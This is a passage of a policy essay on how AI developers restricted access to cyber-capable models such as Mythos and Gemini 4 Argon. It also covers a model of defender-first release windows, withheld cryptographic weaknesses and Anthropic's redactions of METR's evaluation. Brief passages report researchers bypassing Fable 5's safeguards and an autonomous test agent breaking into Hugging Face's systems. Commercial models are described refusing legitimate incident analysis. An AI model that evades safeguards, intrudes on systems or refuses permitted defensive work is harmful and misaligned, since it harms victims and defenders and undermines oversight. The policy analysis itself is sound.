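According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

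Repairs were much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic ran the model itself and reported the flaws to maintainers. By the same date, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies that repaired their own code did better, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, without having to report them to volunteers and wait.

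*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviews the project's records after about five months. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, but its public ledger listed only 2,736 of them and marked 202 as fixed, while its dashboard reported 421 fixes. Garrity also found that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

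Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. He calculated that only 0.8% of findings were fixed, a harsh measure because maintainers had not yet heard about most of them. Anthropic's records are also inconsistent with each other, which is harder to excuse because outsiders need them to judge whether the early access provided any protection.

### The public version

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would pass requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public therefore got a model of the same class as Mythos Preview for most work, while access to the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview remained limited to the partners.

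The US government's order came three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to exclude only foreigners. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the bypass seems to have added little risk.

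Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged.

### How large was the advance?

Restricting a model makes sense only if it can do something that people cannot easily do without it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the model's ability to find flaws and to build attacks that exploit them.

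The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview.

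The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 major organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on the search, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, who had already scanned their code with other AI tools, got five reports from Mythos Preview and confirmed one minor flaw.

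If Epoch AI is right, the restriction mainly withheld a skill that attackers want, while defenders could do much of their searching for flaws with public models. That favours the restriction. But defenders also lost a way to avoid investigating false alarms, because a model that can build a working attack can prove that a suspected flaw is real.

### Google's 13-day restriction

Google did something similar with a new model for programming, office work and cyber defence, which *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 30 September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google at first limited the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts to prevent misuse by hackers, and voluntarily gave the US government early access.

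*Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google would extend access to AI Ultra subscribers once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. On 13 October, a second post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

The restriction lasted 13 days, one day less than maintainers needed on average to fix a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. A period that short can help a company test its safeguards with expert users, but it gives defenders very little time to repair other people's software.

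### Defenders without access

Many defenders could not use these models when they were new. The policy institute IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. Anthropic accepted part of this criticism in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It acknowledged that the first group had included too few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and it chose many of the 150 new members from those industries. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but the expanded project had room for about 200.

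Choosing organisations with widely used software is a sensible way to spread the benefit, since one browser fix protects everyone who installs the update. It does less for a hospital that runs old or custom-made software, because no partner is looking for flaws in it.

Nationality also became a barrier to access in June. About 100 US organisations were reportedly the first to regain access to Mythos 5 (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). When the US government lifted its controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

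Researchers had other complaints. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who suspected exaggeration because outsiders could not evaluate the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, a claim that Epoch AI's evidence supports only in part.

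The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. This supports Anthropic's main claim, but a government institute with special access cannot replace the wider group of researchers who could have tested a public model.

Google had drawn similar criticism in July, when it reserved its security model Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria. An organisation that does not know the criteria cannot show that it qualifies or appeal against a refusal.

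Anthropic has since moved from invitations towards applications. Security teams can apply for its strongest models through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists have a similar programme. The price has also fallen. Partners who had used up their free credits were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for the current version.

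### A model of who gets delayed

It is hard to tell how much the early access helped, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to identify what the answer depends on. It compares four policies for a developer that already has a dangerous model:

- *controlled access*, in which the developer hosts the model or admits only approved users
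- a *defender-first window*, after which the developer publishes the weights
- *safeguarded open weights*, published immediately with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove
- *minimally restricted open weights*, published immediately with few safeguards

Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might respond to being denied access by stealing the model, buying access through an intermediary, training a copy on its answers or using a competitor's model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easily available. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteers, who may have trouble finding any substitute for the model.

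In the model, a substitute arrives at random, at a constant rate. If the rate is 0.95 a year, the average wait is 1/0.95 years, or nearly 13 months. Commey chose the values below for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Rate at which sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute | 0.95 a year | 13 months |
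| λ for defenders | Rate at which ordinary defenders obtain one | 0.70 a year | 17 months |
| μ | Rate at which the selected defenders put protection in place | 2.5 a year | 5 months |
| τ | Length of the window in years | The developer's choice | |

A window gives defenders a real head start only if they finish their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is:

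Chance that protection comes first = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor, μ/(μ+λ), is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed, which is 72% with the illustrative rates. The second is the chance that at least one of the two finishes before the window closes, which is 44% for a two-month window. Multiplying these gives a 32% chance that defenders finish first within the two months.

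The table applies the formula to other cases. The 13-day column matches the length of Google's restriction.

| μ | λ | 13 days | Two months | One year | No closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 8% | 32% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 (defenders twice as fast) | 0.95 | 16% | 53% | 84% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 0.475 (adversaries half as fast) | 8% | 33% | 80% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2% | 6% | 11% | 11% |

In the last row, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. In that case, a year's delay achieves very little, and extending it would hardly help.

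In a short window, defenders' speed matters much more than adversaries' speed. Doubling defenders' speed raises the chance of success in two months from 32% to 53%, while halving adversaries' speed raises it only to 33%. A developer with a two-month window should therefore spend its money on helping people make and install repairs. Most of Anthropic's commitment paid for use of the model, although the company later said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

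Repair records could be used to roughly estimate μ for open-source software. Suppose maintainers fix 39% of the flaws reported to them within five and a half months. If the repair rate is constant, μ is about 1.1 a year, less than half of Commey's illustrative value. With λ still at 0.95, a two-month window then works about 16% of the time, and a one-year window 47%. This estimate could be too low, because a developer may miss repairs that maintainers don't announce, or too high, because users still have to install each repair. Recipients that repair their own code, as Mozilla did, may also be much faster than volunteers, so a single rate may not describe both groups well.

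The formula also leaves out the number of people protected. It describes one typical recipient, and holds only if the protection works and no recipient leaks the model. Commey accounts for coverage separately, because a window that protects 200 organisations may still leave most of the internet exposed.

### When restriction delays defenders more than adversaries

Restricting a model keeps it from both adversaries and defenders until they find substitutes. If adversaries find substitutes first, the restriction gives them more time with the capability than defenders get.

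With Commey's illustrative rates, 61% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after one year of restriction. If the model were instead released to everyone at the start, by the end of that year the release would have added access for the remaining 39% of those adversaries and 50% of defenders, so defenders would have gained more from it.

Defenders can lack a substitute even when good models are on sale. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, an intrusion that OpenAI later traced to its own internal tests of a model with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. This case does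 not establish how often such refusals happen, but a defender cannot wait long for permission during an attack.

Even if restriction delays defenders more, release may still be worse. Commey's comparison so far leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have almost no chance of obtaining a substitute. There may be many of them, and a release gives nearly all of them something new.

The capability may also be more useful to attackers than to defenders. Suppose adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, so release expands defenders' access much more. If each adversary who gains the model can use it five times as effectively as a defender can, release still adds more to the attacking side over a year (0.68 units, compared with 0.61 for defenders). Mythos Preview might be such a case, since its clearest advance was in building attacks.

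Developers also cannot recall published weights. A release can narrow the gap between strong attackers and weak defenders but still increase total harm, because it makes everyone more capable.

Withholding a model does not limit an adversary that already has an equivalent one, and it may leave defenders less prepared. In that case, restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse by others to outweigh that risk.

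### Which policy wins in 2,048 settings

Commey next calculated the net benefit of each policy for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. The inputs include the speed of each side, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the benefits of wide access and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. The table shows how often each policy had the highest net benefit, for the main set of input ranges and for a wider set.

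| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time and minimally restricted weights 0.5%. The share for controlled access quadruples between the narrowest and widest ranges, although the equations stay the same. These percentages describe the settings Commey chose to examine, not the chance that a policy is right for a real model, so a campaigner who quoted the 43.6% as evidence for open weights would be misusing it.

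The results are more useful for identifying which inputs matter. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of the settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wide access increased. Adversaries' speed had a smaller effect, reducing the share from 25.3% to 12.9%. People who disagree about withholding a model may therefore make more progress by estimating the number of new attackers and the value of wide access than by arguing about how soon a foreign competitor will catch up.

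The defender-first window was the best policy in 642 settings, but in 118 of them its lead was too small to mean much. With all inputs at their illustrative values, the best window lasted 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this as advice, partly because the calculation capped the window at two years.

### Applying the model to Mythos

Commey's window ends when the developer publishes the weights, but Anthropic has kept its Mythos models on hosted servers. It gave the public a version with most of the hacking ability blocked, and vetted users still have the stronger one. Of Commey's four policies, this most resembles controlled access with a growing list of users. The release of Fable 5, nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing, did not give attackers the restricted ability, so those nine weeks were not a complete defender-first window.

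Defenders' head start with Mythos effectively ends when another company offers a comparable model without strong safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Its later test results suggest that at least one competitor had one within eight months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a simulated attack test on which Mythos Preview had scored 29.2%, although the two scores come from different tasks.

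Because Anthropic hosts its Mythos models, it avoids the cost of irrecoverable weights, which counts against both open policies in Commey's model.

But a hosted service can fail for all its users at once. The government's order in June cut off all partners from Mythos 5, including those using it for defence. Commey's illustrative case assumes that controlled access carries no such risk. Across the 2,048 settings, the share in which controlled access came out best fell from 25.8% to 12.7% as the assumed harm from such a failure increased. A developer could reduce this risk by arranging in advance for hospitals, power companies and other essential users to keep a vetted backup model on their own computers, as Commey recommends.

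### What a regulator could measure

Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured well. A regulator could collect useful evidence on several of them by requiring developers and recipients to keep dated records.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time from access to working protection (μ) | Record when each recipient gets access, finds a flaw, fixes it and sees users install the repair | Anthropic's ledger covers part of this, but Garrity found that it had received only two bulk updates |
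| Coverage | Compare the recipients with a list of organisations that run essential systems | About 200 recipients by June, against hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expects to need access |
| Public substitutes (part of λ) | Give each new open-weight model the same security tests | In July, AISI found the best ones level with closed models released four to seven months earlier |
| Refusals of defensive work | Send hosted models a standard set of real incidents and time how long an exemption takes | The Hugging Face case |
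| Harm by newly enabled attackers | Compare incident reports before and after similar releases | Not yet measured |

The adversaries' full rate is much harder to measure, because a state that has stolen a model will not report it and tests of public models cannot detect a secret one. A regulator can confirm that a substitute exists once somebody publishes it, but can only estimate whether adversaries had one earlier.

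The time lag of open models also differs from λ, because a model may be free to download and still need more computing power than a small criminal group has. AISI's comparison of advertised prices suggests that cost is becoming less of a barrier. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with two recent Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These prices leave out skilled staff and access to a target, which a real attack would need.

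With such records, a developer could end a defender-first window when defenders reach agreed milestones rather than on a preset date. For example, the window might end once repairs for the most serious flaws have been tested and a set share of essential users have installed them. Commey would also review the decision whenever a comparable foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply, somebody removes the safeguards, or defenders fail to deliver the promised protection. A final deadline would still be useful, because a company that earns money from restricted access has less reason to help its partners reach the milestones quickly.

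## Two refusals to publish in 2026: cryptographic weaknesses and a redacted evaluation

A company that withholds dangerous information may also profit from keeping it secret, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason mattered more. The two motives are easier to distinguish in two refusals from late 2026, because the companies gave their reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of weaknesses in widely used cryptography to keep attackers from using them, which is hazard withholding. Anthropic also removed evidence from an outside evaluation of its research to protect trade secrets, which is mainly commercial withholding.

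### The weaknesses in cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create and very hard to solve. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, for example, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. If someone finds a shortcut for such a problem, every product that relies on it becomes weaker at once. Users then have to switch to cryptography built on a different problem, because correcting one program's code does not help.

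On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers at each company had worked separately from those at the other. The companies answered only some of the obvious questions, and did not say whether both groups had found the same weaknesses.

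| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Do the weaknesses exist? | Yes, and they always have |
| Which algorithms have them? | Withheld |
| How did the companies find them? | By testing unreleased models; the methods are withheld |
| When did they find them? | In recent months; the exact dates are withheld |
| Which standards are safe? | The US government's post-quantum standards |
| What should people do? | Switch to those standards |

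The US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose the post-quantum standards to withstand quantum computers, which could solve some of the older problems quickly. The standards rely on different mathematics, so they also avoid the newly found weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems to them several years from now, but will do so in the first half of 2027.

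The companies can defend their decision to withhold the algorithm's name. A software vendor normally needs the details of a flaw to write a fix. Here the fix already exists and is the same whichever algorithm is weak, so engineers can start work without learning anything an attacker could use. Naming the algorithm would tell attackers which one to attack with their own models, and Madhavapeddy's experiment with software bugs suggests that a model can make substantial progress from a rough hint.

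Keeping the methods secret still deprives defenders of useful information. A hospital that can replace only one system this year cannot tell which of its systems is most exposed. Outside cryptographers also cannot check whether the methods threaten other algorithms, including the recommended ones. The companies themselves point out that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them, and this testing works best when many people can take part.

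Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the post-quantum standards, and the companies say the new weaknesses are unrelated to them. This suggests that Anthropic decides case by case which cryptographic research to publish.

### The official warnings

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government before they told the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The first public sign came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. The NSA helps protect the government's most sensitive networks and also intercepts foreign communications. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including the two laboratories, backed the call the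 same day. The *Financial Times* connected the warning to the laboratories' models on 3 December, and the laboratories confirmed the connection two days later.

These warnings differed in urgency. The NSA wanted an immediate change. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and described a second government notice, from the cybersecurity agency CISA, as a call to speed up the move. All three messages could be right. Replacing cryptography takes years, so the work has to start well before an attack is likely, and government secrets may need protection for decades. But a reader who saw only one of them could easily have panicked or done nothing.

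Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid. The centre said that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, but Whitehouse saw no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed the centre, so the centre's confirmation was not fully independent, but it came from people with the expertise to question the claim.

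Investors had less information. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. It also relays the Financial Times's finding that the discoveries do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. That finding offered little reassurance to Bitcoin owners, because Bitcoin uses a different kind of cryptography. When a company withholds the name of a weak algorithm, people may also lose confidence in sound ones.

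The NSA's involvement creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that intercepts communications could exploit a weakness for as long as nobody else knows about it. Its advice to switch immediately suggests it put defence first, at least for American systems. But without the exact dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

### Whether secrecy buys enough time

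Anthropic and OpenAI cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for looking for weaknesses, since defenders are better off if they find one first. But it is a weaker argument for keeping the methods secret, because secrecy gains less time if adversaries will soon find the methods anyway.

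Commey's model of early access applies here too. If there is no closing date, the defenders' chance of finishing first is their speed divided by the two sides' combined speed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an organisation needs two years on average to switch and an adversary needs one year to find the same weakness.

| Situation | Average time to switch | Average time to find the weakness | Chance that the switch comes first |
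|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2 years | 1 year | 33% |
| A warning that speeds up only defenders | 1 year | 1 year | 50% |
| A warning that speeds up both sides equally | 1 year | 6 months | 33% |
| A warning that speeds up only defenders, with secrecy that slows adversaries | 1 year | 2 years | 67% |

An announcement therefore helps only if it speeds up defenders more than adversaries. The companies' approach makes sense on this reasoning, because they gave defenders a remedy and told adversaries little more than that a weakness exists. Even that gives a state with a capable model a reason to spend money looking for it.

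The model leaves out messages that people have already sent. Spies can record encrypted traffic and store it until they can read it, and switching to better cryptography does not protect those copies. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect encryption as well as digital signatures. If they do affect encryption, publishing the methods could expose old secrets even after everyone has switched.

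Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The models may also refuse to help honest cryptographers, just as commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff during an attack.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The second case concerns how much AI is speeding up the development of its successors. If development gets faster, developers and governments have less time to test each new model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of this question at a leading laboratory.

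Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

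METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
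| The index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models about twice as fast as before, and about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI.

The published figures leave a lot of room for disagreement, since a year would bring hardly more progress than it used to at 1.1 times the old speed, but nearly three years' worth at 2.9 times. METR had seen more evidence that could help settle the matter, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow future progress. He takes METR to be implying that its full case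 is stronger than the one it could publish.

Readers cannot check that. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine them. More readers help most when evidence is ambiguous, because another specialist may notice an explanation the first group missed.

An earlier document shows how an omission can affect a safety conclusion. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the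 private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference is numerically small but matters near a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public report had much less reason to suspect this.

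### The dispute with Parliament

Liam Byrne chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which examines AI policy in Britain. On 27 November he asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Faisal (2026) explains in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Anthropic had a week to provide it or justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the omitted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other AI developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify, calling this a trade-off that Anthropic would continue to assess.

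Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, in a letter the committee published. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial information, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's best defence is that few companies would open their records to an evaluator that could publish everything it found, so a rule against redaction might produce reports based on less evidence. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

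Some commercial secrets may also be dangerous to publish. If Anthropic has learned how to make AI research twice as fast, publishing the details could help competitors with weaker safety practices do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and publishing such details would work against that. But this reasoning could justify withholding almost any useful AI research. It is also convenient for a company that still uses the methods itself, and White's letter puts the commercial reason first.

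Byrne sees the seriousness of the findings as the main reason to share the evidence. His committee is responsible for judging risks to the country, and it does not compete with Anthropic. He wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that leading AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. If the politicians on the committee struggle to interpret data that puzzled METR, they could ask technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, to read the report for them.

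Cotra (2026) makes a broader case for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for outside auditors to simply verify a company's claims. Accountants can vouch for a company's books because the rules for keeping them are well known, but AI evaluators have no settled methods for measuring the danger, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught a model to pass it. Other researchers need to see the evidence so that they can develop those methods.

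### Who controls an evaluator's report

Two days before Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had publicly said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had publicly endorsed "editorial independence".

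According to people familiar with the talks, the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone placed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second measure is a reasonable way to limit leaks without changing a report, but observation could discourage staff from speaking freely. One person told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a laboratory considers its most valuable property, so some disputes over redaction are hard to avoid.

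Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill, because the companies choose their reviewers. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October for what the company called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

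The terms between Anthropic and METR show that a right to publish is only part of an evaluator's independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact METR's work under an earlier agreement, and reported that the company had made no redactions. On 15 October Anthropic announced deeper access for six METR staff, who could publish their conclusions without a veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic kept the power to require redaction of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

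Anthropic removed nothing from the earlier review, which it could have blocked entirely, but removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment. This is probably because the November assessment drew on more confidential material. It used interviews and detailed research data, while the earlier review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

METR did secure the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Without these disclosures, readers would have mistaken the published evidence for all of it.

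### Tests for separating the two motives

A company can have both motives at once. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Four tests can help separate these motives, and they work best on individual items rather than on a whole document.

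**Each redaction should have a stated reason.** A hazard reason should name who could misuse the information and how, as Navaie's form for restricting research requires. A commercial reason should name the advantage a competitor would gain. Withholding the cryptographic methods easily meets the hazard standard, because a criminal or spy could use them to attack protected systems. Withholding the discovery dates is much harder to justify on hazard grounds. The dates might hint at how difficult the search was, but they would also let outsiders judge whether the companies reported the weaknesses as promptly as they claim.

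In METR's case, Anthropic gave one general reason for all the redactions, and when Byrne asked for an explanation of each, White repeated it. METR's table of evidence could easily include a column showing whether each item would help misusers, competitors or both. California already requires developers to explain redactions in certain safety documents. A label alone would not be enough, though, because if regulators allow redactions of hazards more readily than redactions of trade secrets, companies will have a reason to label their trade secrets as hazards.

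Someone outside the company who is neither a competitor nor likely to misuse the material can read it and report whether the stated reason for withholding it is true. In the cryptography case, the US government received the findings and a British agency confirmed that they were valid. This is better than relying on the companies alone, but both governments also collect intelligence. Adding a few university cryptographers, bound to secrecy but free to dispute the companies' claims about which standards are safe, would help.

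METR was an outside reader too, which makes Anthropic's refusal more defensible than if nobody had seen the evidence. But Anthropic had chosen METR and set the terms, so Byrne's second request, from a committee Anthropic did not choose, is a better test. Fear of helping competitors explains why Anthropic would not publish the evidence, but not why members of Parliament could not read it in confidence. If Anthropic refuses again, it will need another reason, such as a risk of leaks, and the committee could then offer stricter conditions.

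The danger from a hazard should fall as defences improve, so a company can usually name the event that would allow publication. The cryptographic methods might be released once banks, hospitals and governments have switched to the new standards, or later if old messages would still be at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a deadline for switching their own systems but no date or condition for releasing the methods. They could at least publish a hash of their findings now, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that others can later check what the companies knew.

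Commercial secrets should expire because they become outdated. METR's estimate suggests that this happens sooner than it used to. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, and its methods change as quickly as its test scores, a research secret from October 2026 will be about as outdated after one year as it once would have been after two. Anthropic would therefore lose little by promising to review every redaction after a year. White's assurance that the company will continue to assess the trade-off doesn't include a date.

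Neither case has a route of appeal that outsiders can use. An appeal forces a company to defend its reason to somebody with the power to reject it. Consulting the government about the cryptographic weaknesses was not an appeal, because the government helped make the decision. Byrne's second letter was an appeal of a kind, but he had to address it to the company that had just refused him. Mowshowitz would have the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena would be binding but slow, and relying on subpoenas would turn each dispute into a political contest.

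An agreed arbitrator would be quicker. METR and Anthropic could appoint one before an evaluation starts, bar that person from working for any AI developer, and set a short deadline for decisions. The arbitrator could have a sensitive passage made less specific instead of deleting it. For example, a range of speeds might replace a chart of training methods, so that readers could judge how strong the evidence is without competitors learning how Anthropic achieved those speeds. Appeals over the cryptographic methods would need more caution, because an attacker might learn where to look from even a short summary.

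## Law in Europe, California and Washington

Byrne could ask Anthropic for METR's full report, but he had no quick way to make the company hand it over. Laws can compel disclosure or forbid publication, and the main AI laws in Europe and California mostly compel disclosure, by making developers of powerful models assess the risks and document the results. The US government reviews some models before release under an arrangement it calls voluntary. None of these systems requires researchers in general to get a licence before publishing, and such a requirement would be hard to defend under the US Constitution.

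### Research and open source under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to developers in any country who put a model on the EU market. Article 2 exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore train and study a dangerous model without any duties under the Act.

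The legal position is less clear once the laboratory publishes. If a university posts weights under a licence that allows commercial use, it can no longer easily claim that they are solely for research. But the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and giving weights away may not count as one. A recital also states that people who develop models for scientific research need not meet the duties on general-purpose models. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them, so the university has a good case that it is exempt, though a court could disagree.

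A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Article 53 requires its developer to provide:

- technical documentation, which regulators can request
- information for companies that build on the model
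- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the training data

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use. The exemption makes sense because outsiders can learn much of what they need from the model itself. They cannot learn from it what data it was trained on, so the summary is still compulsory.

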